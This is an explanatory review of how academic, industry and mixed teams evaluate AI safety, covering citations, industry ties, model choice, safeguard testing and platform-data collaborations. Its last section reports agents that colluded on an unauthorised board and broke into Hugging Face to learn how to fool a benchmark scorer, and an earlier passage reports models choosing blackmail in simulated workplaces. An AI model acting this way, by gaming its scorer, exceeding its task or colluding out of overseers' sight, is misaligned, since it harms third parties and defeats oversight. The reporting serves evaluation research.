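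Companies' papers were also cited more, averaging 78 citations each across all generative AI research, compared with 22 for universities' papers. For safety research, Strauss and colleagues give total citations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more than any of the six universities.

The averages depend heavily on a few famous papers. OpenAI's average was 278 citations, while Microsoft's was 32, barely above the University of Washington's 30. The data left out the roughly 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's average to about 480. Citations are also weak evidence about the quality of a safety test, since many researchers cite a lab's paper because they use its model or training method.

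### Mixed teams in AI research before 2021

The evidence on mixed teams covers older AI research in general. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared academic, industry and mixed teams at AI conferences from 1995 to 2020 in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. Their data end before ChatGPT and include fields such as robotics and computer vision, so they are best treated as historical evidence.

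The first measure was impact, defined as whether a paper was among the 10% of AI papers from its year with the most citations after five years. Papers from mixed teams were the most likely to reach that group, followed by those from industry teams and then academic ones.

Mixed teams also tended to be larger and to include more prominent researchers, which could explain their success. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of the logarithm of each paper's citations after three years to 149,303 papers, controlling for the number of authors, the length of their careers, their h-index and the paper's subfield. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

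Without the controls, mixed teams led academic teams by 0.49 on the logarithmic citation scale and industry teams by 0.23. With all the controls, the leads fell to 0.33 and 0.14. If these are natural logarithms, the lead over academic teams fell from about 63% more citations to about 39% more. Liang and colleagues write at one point that the advantage "goes away" after controls and at another that it diminished, and their estimates support the second statement.

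Controlling for team size may also remove part of the effect of collaboration. If a company's engineers join a professor's project and make a larger experiment possible, the additional authors are a benefit of mixing. On the other hand, the controls cannot account for every way the teams differed from the start. A company may choose academics who already have a promising idea, which neither career length nor an h-index would reveal.

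The second measure was novelty, which Liang and colleagues inferred from reference lists. For every pair of journals or conferences a paper cited, they compared how often other papers cited the same pair with how often chance would predict. A paper that cited both a machine learning conference and a radiology journal might score as novel because few others combined the two. The novelty score depended on a paper's most unusual pairs, and a separate conventionality score used the median pair.

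Liang and colleagues conclude that mixed teams behaved much like industry teams and lacked the novelty of academic ones. However, in their statistical model with all the controls, academic teams scored 9.5, mixed teams 2.0 and industry teams −11.5, which puts mixed teams closer to the academics. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier work by Jee and colleagues, who found, by contrast, that mixed teams were more likely than others to produce novel and important knowledge.

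The citations and novelty of mixed papers also varied with who led the team. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author has often supervised it. Liang and colleagues found that mixed papers had the high citations and low novelty typical of industry teams when both of these authors came from industry. When both were academics, the papers had lower citations and higher novelty, as academic papers did. Yamauchi and Katsurai identified 1,919 mixed papers at two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that academics led most of them. The content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers.

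If safety research follows the same pattern, mixed teams are unlikely to all behave alike. Adding one lab employee to a professor's team for technical help, or one professor to a lab's team, might change the evaluation very little. But this is an inference from citations and reference lists, and a paper's novelty doesn't determine how strict its failure criterion is.

### Ties that author lists miss

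All of these counts classify researchers by their current employers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) also included past links. They examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. A link counted as a disclosable tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

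They found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the author list, the funding statement or elsewhere. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 8% of all the papers had a company employee as an author, so at least 41% had no author employed by one of the companies but had an author with a recent tie to one. A count based on employers would have classified those papers as academic.

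Bak-Coleman and colleagues also grouped the papers by the references they shared. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tested users' responses to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. They were close to average in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks.

This could be because companies prefer research that blames users over research that blames their products, or because people who study users need more help from the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the ties changed researchers' interests or the companies chose researchers who already had suitable interests. They compared topics and did not test whether researchers with ties reported milder findings on the same topic.

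The result also depends on a broad definition of a tie. The most common kind was a past collaboration, which may have involved no money. A grant from Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook, on the reasoning that research on social media can affect every platform. One author's tie was enough to classify the whole paper, so a much larger share of papers than of authors had ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie. If a fifth of researchers have ties and teams form at random, about half of three-author teams will include at least one of them.

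Journal policies leave room for disagreement about which ties matter. Springer's policy *Competing Interests* asks authors to report interests "directly or indirectly related to the work" from the previous three years, and adds that reporting a financial relationship does not imply that it is inappropriate. A reader could reasonably care about a large recent grant and ignore a paper written four years ago with a Microsoft employee. The 49% figure is best understood as the share of papers with a tie worth knowing about, not as an estimate of how many papers a company influenced.

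In another respect, 49% is probably too low. The search could not detect undisclosed gifts, shares or most consulting work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked its coverage against CVs that some journal editors had posted. Public funding records showed company money in only 14% of the years in which those editors had received it. The true share of papers with ties need not be several times higher, though, because the search may often have found other ties for the authors whose funding it missed.

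AI safety research probably has at least as many industry ties as social media research. In both fields, companies hold data and systems that researchers want, and joint authorship is much more common in AI. About 52% of the open safety datasets had an industry author, compared with 8% of the social media papers. Under the journals' rules, each joint paper also gives its academic authors a tie that lasts for several years and still counts when they next publish without the company.

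The effect on topics may carry over less well to safety evaluation. Running an experiment on Facebook's ranking system requires Meta's cooperation, but researchers can usually find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice by asking it. Companies therefore have less power over which safety questions outsiders can study, at least for models available to the public.

The disclosure rate may not apply to safety datasets either, because the social media papers came from journals with explicit disclosure rules. Only two of the 144 safety datasets appeared in journals. Most appeared at conferences, and 32 came only with a preprint or a blog post, where such rules may not apply. A search limited to direct company ties would also miss money that reaches safety researchers through charities. A useful next step would be to search the funding and publication histories of the people who made the 69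 academic datasets, including any support from charities.

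## Which models each kind of team tests

Academic teams mostly test models they can afford and access, while labs tend to start with the models they plan to release next. A mixed team could get newer models through its lab author, but it might then have less opportunity or desire to test competitors' models.

### What limits academic teams

Labs price their APIs mainly for businesses, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) says the cost may be prohibitive for individual researchers and students. Labs also restrict access from some regions, including China, whose researchers write many of the papers at major AI conferences. These barriers have created a market for unofficial resellers. Buying from one breaks the labs' terms of service, and the reseller may supply a different model from the one it advertises. If it does, the researchers' paper will name the wrong model.

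Price matters little for a short test such as Mount Sinai's 960 one-letter answers, but much more for long runs by AI agents.

The choice of model also affects whether anyone can repeat the work. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, warns that companies do not guarantee that a model will behave the same way from one version to the next. Models with published weights avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. They also allow tests that need a model's internal computations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho used four models with published weights because they were trying to detect lies partly from those computations. They could not have done the same with ChatGPT or Claude without help from OpenAI or Anthropic.

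Terms of use can stop a study altogether. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) created simulated patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, to find out whether consumer chatbots change their health advice to suit the user. But terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the websites, and the team could not reset a session to a known starting point or tell which version of a model had answered. An API would have been easier to use but might have left out the personalisation they wanted to study. Their paper reports these obstacles and has no results on the chatbots themselves. Academic testing is still possible in some cases, since the Mount Sinai team got its answers through a public web page. The obstacles mainly affect studies that need many realistic users or a fixed version of the product.

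Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, calculated the time from the newest model's release to publication for 1,845 publications, many of them medical, that evaluated language models. The median was 504.5 days for journal articles and 218 days for preprints. Slow peer review explains only part of the difference. Among 545 articles with usable submission dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish. The time before submission includes planning, testing and writing, and sometimes rejection by another journal.

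*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller collection. The median model age was 395 days in 25 journal articles and 56 days in 14 preprints. The collection's only laboratory report tested a 49-day-old model, but one report is too few to show that labs publish faster. Preprints can also be badly out of date. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

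Benchmarks also go out of date. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people in universities and companies who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method. Only one regularly updated theirs, and the other four had no plans to. One developer had published theirs, presented it at a conference and never learned whether anyone used it. A university team that publishes a benchmark has little reason to keep running it on new models, since a second paper with the same prompts would bring little credit.

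### What labs choose to test

A lab has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to release, so it has a practical reason to test that model first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested only the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side, and others read information cards. Google had already published some of the results in its release documents for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper explained the methods and added findings, such as how often the model used manipulative tactics.

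One ordinary reason to leave out competitors' models is that a study like this needs new participants for every model it adds. Labs may also learn more from their own products. Industry participants interviewed by Li and colleagues said their evaluations had to inform company decisions, and that they relied more on internal tests, user logs and user feedback than on published benchmarks. A company has user logs only for its own models.

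Labs sometimes test competitors' models. For *Agentic Misalignment*, a study reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, into simulated workplaces. Models from every major developer sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmail, when these served their goals. Including competitors made the result more informative because it showed that the problem was not specific to Anthropic's training. It was also convenient for Anthropic, since a failure shared by every company is less embarrassing than one found only in Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, as Technology Magazine describes in *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

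Outside evaluators have rarely had access to models more than a few weeks before launch, even when a lab cooperates, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI went further by giving outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final release candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute. After release, the company lets evaluators publish without its approval if they tested the released model, so their work on internal versions may never become public. Published papers may therefore make outside evaluators' work look less current than it is.

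### How far papers trail the best models

A model's age is a crude measure of how outdated it is, because a cheap new model can be weaker than an expensive old one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures capability instead. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a research paper database, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to select 18,574 papers from 112,303 candidates, keeping those that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The study focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and many of the papers fall into a catch-all category. It does not cover safety evaluation as a field, although some of the medical papers would probably count as safety evaluations.

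Their measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, so a paper that tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Opus 4.5 was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points.

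The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, about 1.3 times the gap between those two Claude models. The measure counts only the best model each paper tested, which gives an advantage to papers that tested several. Even so, only about 17% of the papers included the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search stated a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

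Authors who report their test dates may be more careful in general, including about which model they choose. The assumed delay of 180 days could also be too short. When the researchers assumed 365 days, the overall median fell to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with known dates. When they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. The model tested in the typical paper therefore clearly trailed the best public model even on the day of testing, but the gap could have been a small step or a whole generation.

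The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best public models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

Many papers also described their findings too broadly. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, not about the models tested, and the odds of this rose 23% with each year of publication. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts specified whether this reasoning was turned on. A doctor who reads that "AI" gives unsafe advice may have no easy way to find out that the researchers tested a weak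 model on its default settings.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in gap size between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). They had expected the negative papers to have larger gaps. The result counts against the suspicion that critics pick weak models to make AI look bad, at least in these fields.

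*Frontier Lag* cannot show whether labs or mixed teams test better models than academic teams. The researchers had planned to include authors' type of affiliation in one analysis, as a proxy for access, but dropped it because their final data lacked it. Adding it would help but would not settle the question, because the study excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, which a lab or its partners can test but others cannot.

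### Why an old model can mislead in either direction

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Newer models can be both better at refusing and more capable of harm, so results from older models may overstate or understate the danger of newer ones.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models 39 dangerous chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them. OpenAI's newer o1 complied with only 10–15%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anyone who had tested only GPT-4o would have underestimated OpenAI's newest safeguards.

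The null result in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues carries the opposite danger. It came from mid-2025 models, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Tests on AI agents can become outdated in the same way. A test showing that a 2024 model could not escape a closed environment would have been a poor guide to what the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could do.

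Newer models do not always behave better. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in the users, or in who submits feedback. Still, readers cannot assume that findings of harm in older models overstate the harm from newer ones.

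### Before and after safeguards

Labs also have more than one version of the same model. Testing a version without safeguards, which does not refuse requests, gives an estimate of how much harm the model could help someone do if its protections failed. Testing the public version measures how well those protections work.

Testing only a model's dangerous abilities, or only its refusals, can mislead. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, the lab may be able to offer it through an API, but it must protect the weights from thieves, who could remove the safeguards. If a model has no dangerous abilities but answers every harmful request, it may be safe to release, but the lab would still need better safeguards before building a more capable successor.

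A lab can test its own models with and without safeguards. An academic team can normally test a commercial model only with safeguards in place. If the model's weights are published, the team can do both, because it can train a version that refuses much less. Bowen and colleagues, at the nonprofit FAR.AI, did this with Meta's Llama 3 models and found that refusals fell sharply while scores on a chemistry test stayed about the same.

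For commercial models, the researchers substituted about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough that the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The two OpenAI models scored similarly on knowledge but had very different refusal rates, which neither kind of test would have shown alone. The method is limited because answering exam questions correctly is far from being able to make a weapon. The refusal rates are also imprecise, since 10–15% of 39 questions is only four to six answers.

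Labs did not always use their access to models without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had compared o1 before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic reported tests of dangerous capabilities on a version that seldom refused, but gave no comparable results for a version with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only after adding safeguards, and Meta described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar weapons in a single vague sentence. Outside evaluators mostly tested the public versions, though OpenAI has since given some of them versions without safeguards.

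A mixed team could compare a commercial model with and without its safeguards if the team's lab author arranged access to both versions. That would be one of the best reasons to collaborate, because an academic team cannot get the unsafeguarded version by spending more money or working faster.

### Six evaluations compared

The table below gives six examples from 2025 and 2026. They illustrate how the choices differ but are not a representative sample. Only one comes from a mixed team and only one from a lab. FAR.AI counts as academic because it is a nonprofit. METR has its own category because it tested the model in partnership with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists this evaluation and others like it. Most of the model ages are approximate. They are based on public release dates, including those in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large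 language model research* (2026).

| Type of team | Evaluation | Authors' employers | Models tested | Age of newest model at publication | More than one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly Mount Sinai | ChatGPT Health | Two days when testing began | No |
| Academic | Bowen and colleagues, March 2025 | FAR.AI | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 3 months | Yes |
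| Academic | Goyal and colleagues, November 2026 | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | More than a year | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | METR, June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | At most about 2 months | No |
| Mixed | Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Anthropic, ACS Research Group, University of Toronto | Claude models on Claude.ai, mostly Sonnet 4.5 | About 4 months | No |
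| Lab | Akbulut and colleagues, March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | About 4 months | No |

The newest model in the table is ChatGPT Health, which a team with no lab author began testing two days after its launch. Goyal and colleagues used the four oldest models, and their method required published weights. In these examples, the research question explains the models' ages better than the authors' employers do.

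### Whether mixed teams test newer models and fewer competitors

A lab partner makes the most difference before a model's release, when academics cannot otherwise test it. After release, academics can use the same public product as everyone else, and their main disadvantages are cost and slow publication. A lab co-author might arrange free use of the model, but would do little to shorten the months that academics spend on analysis, writing and peer review. Mixed teams therefore probably test newer models than academic teams when they study unreleased ones, and may have little or no advantage otherwise. This inference is based on who has access, because neither Gringras and Salahshoor nor Gabashvili compared authors by employer.

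The case that mixed teams test fewer competitors is stronger when they use a lab's private data or systems. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, which academics could not have collected without Anthropic. But Anthropic does not have equivalent records for ChatGPT or Gemini, so the study could not show whether Claude was better or worse than its competitors. A team that used one lab's unreleased models, or its models without safeguards, would also learn more about that lab's models but be unable to compare them with others, even if the lab had no wish to avoid the comparison.

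This argument does not apply to mixed teams that use public APIs. They can test any company's models, as Anthropic did with 16 models and as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did without a lab author. If such teams still left out competitors' models more often than academic teams did, commercial interest would become a more likely explanation. Researchers could check this using the 144 safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues sorted by type of team. They could record which models each paper tested, when those models came out and whether the work needed private access, then compare academic and mixed teams on the papers that did not need private access.

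## What access to company data and systems changes

A company can give its research partners things that outsiders cannot buy, such as records of what users saw, control over a live product and logs of its own internal tests. In the best-documented example, academics and Meta staff ran experiments together inside Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, while an independent observer sat in on their meetings. These experiments are evidence about AI safety research only by analogy, because they did not evaluate an AI model. But the academics were in much the same position as an AI lab's university partners, since the company controlled the product and the data.

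### How the Facebook election study worked

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers, as Iyer explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Together they planned 17 papers.

The terms appear in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the first four papers. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and worked with Meta's researchers on the code. Meta could not block any result and had no right to approve papers before publication. The team also preregistered its plan, publicly filing the outcomes it would test and how it would test them before the data were available. This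 made it harder for either side to search the results for a convenient finding.

In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, the project's observer and a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says many academics who collaborate with social media companies become temporary employees, which lets them handle the data directly. The academics on this project refused, to avoid any financial tie to Meta, and this made them more dependent on its staff. Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they never had records of individual users on their own computers.

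Nyhan and colleagues studied the theory that Facebook polarises people by mostly showing them content from others who share their politics. Earlier researchers had to rely on what users remembered seeing, or on brief experiments with simulated posts. With Meta's data, the team could measure what American adults on Facebook actually saw. For the median user, 50.4% of that content came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% came from sources with opposing politics.

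The team then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower. These sources fell to 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. In surveys after the election, the researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

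Iyer describes similar results from other experiments in the project. Showing posts in chronological order made people spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram. It also raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Removing reshared posts did not change polarisation either. The same project included the experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the election, which had a borderline effect on votes for Donald Trump.

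Some findings were less favorable to Meta. A study of 208 million Facebook users found that audiences for political news were divided by ideology. The division was wider in the news people saw and engaged with than in the news they could have seen, and both the algorithm and users' own sharing contributed to it.

The project was still producing papers in July 2026, when Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) published *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu reviewed it in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. The team removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half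 of its nearly 16,000 volunteers, and none of the ten outcomes it tracked on each platform changed.

### Independence by permission

Wagner observed 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read the project's emails and drafts. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking" but argued that the project should not be a model for others. Wagner wrote that the research was independent, but that "it was independence by permission from Meta". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger agrees with Wagner and counts 18 uses of the word "independent" in Meta's press release.

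Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also would not let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they tested simpler changes such as a chronological feed. The null results are therefore evidence that a few simple changes did little over a few months. The academics could not test whether a better-designed Facebook would do more.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides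 had misunderstood each other. Wagner did see Meta's researchers offer advice freely on methods.

Meta's influence on the order of the papers is also hard to interpret. Its researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they thought these were the least likely to show large effects. Many of the first headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because the experiments were also quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal.

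The academics had control over the papers but not over how Meta described them. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone cause harmful affective polarization". Wagner replied that no serious researcher thinks social media is the only cause, and that Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence. The academics did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

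Collaboration also took a lot of time. The researchers rushed to design the experiments in 2020 and published the first results three years later. By the time the July 2026 paper appeared, Meta had ended the American fact-checking programme the experiment relied on, so nobody could run it there again. The academics also relied on their own institutions to pay for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner points out that researchers in many other places could not afford to turn down a company's funding.

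Access like this may also go mostly to people who already have it. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones, though their better data, the companies' publicity or their authors' prominence could explain the difference.

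### A feed that changed during the experiment

The most serious criticism of the project's results came from outside it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed while the experiments were running, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's normal algorithm, so the changes altered the baseline. The paper on that experiment did not report them.

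Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the changes using a separate Meta dataset that records views of links. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original paper had found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. If untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the chronological feed and 5.9% of the algorithmic one, the algorithmic share was 41% lower. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24%, it would have been about 7.8% without them, or 22% lower than the chronological share. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes began in early November, when the experiment was almost half over. It is also uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

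The original authors stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had acknowledged in their paper that changes to the algorithm could affect the interpretation. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

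As its authors say, the experiment fairly compared two feeds that people had in late 2020. But the paper also concluded more broadly that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as rising polarisation, which invited readers to apply its results to Facebook's usual algorithm. The criticism is strongest for the findings about what people saw. It explains less about why their attitudes didn't change, although a cleaner feed for everyone may have left less for the experiments to remove. In the experiment published in 2026, Facebook users lost only about three of the 250 posts they would have seen each day.

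Researchers inside a company also tend to use its measurements. Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook classifier to estimate each user's politics. The 2026 paper counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so any source they missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times as much total impact when unflagged by fact-checkers as when flagged. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of such collaborations, argues that findings are harder to replicate when they rely on a platform's classifiers.

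The same problems could affect a mixed team in AI safety. A lab could update its model or filters during a study. Preregistration would not prevent this, because it commits the researchers to a plan but not the company. A lab author could at least warn the others about the change, if they knew about it and thought to mention it.

### What OpenAI and MIT learned from ChatGPT's logs

In 2025, four OpenAI employees and seven MIT Media Lab researchers together published two papers on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff led the paper that relied mainly on the company's records, and MIT's researchers led the other, a randomised trial.

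For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the team wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about conversations, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The model first answered five broad questions, on subjects such as loneliness and dependence, and went on to the narrower ones only if the answer to a related broad question was yes. It made about 36 million judgements on more than 3 million conversations.

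The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They followed around 6,000 heavy users over three months and received 4,076 replies to a survey of both groups. Signs of emotional involvement were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. Only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

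An outside team could also have surveyed ChatGPT users, but it could not have identified the heaviest users or compared people's answers with their actual use. The survey was still limited to people who used the website and chose to reply.

An automated system labeled the 3 million conversations. Nobody read them, and the researchers did not store the text for the study. This protected users' privacy but prevented the team, including its MIT members, from checking surprising labels against the conversations. The team had tested each question on a small set of internal examples and expected some mistakes. It reports that the labels correlated with the survey answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

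The researchers published their questions, so anyone can apply them to conversations users agree to share. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the original conversations, and a new sample of volunteers would probably miss many of the unusual users who mattered most. The study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations by Sharma and colleagues has a similar limitation, because other researchers can't draw their own sample from Anthropic's records.

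The trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is easier to repeat. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

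People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, might have increased both their loneliness and their use. The evidence comparing voice with text is stronger because the researchers assigned these at random. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but the voices' advantages faded with heavy use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

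The average participant in the trial used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The trial therefore provided little evidence about the extreme users in OpenAI's logs, and the logs could not show whether heavy use had caused those users' problems, so the causal effect of very heavy use remains unknown. An independent team with enough money could run a similar trial by recruiting its own volunteers and giving a model similar instructions through an API. It would need OpenAI's help mainly to find out how many people use ChatGPT very heavily.

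### What internal records showed about the Hugging Face break-in

Apollo Research argues that evaluators who see only finished models see them too late. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this claim, because three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later examined some of OpenAI's internal records. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own report the same day (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

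The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The records gave the investigators evidence of the agents' motives. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and many of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the other agents. Some even gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Hugging Face could see from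 its own systems when the attack ended, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

Tests of finished models would also have missed the main model involved, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This strongly supports Apollo's argument, at least for dangers that arise while a lab is developing and testing its models.

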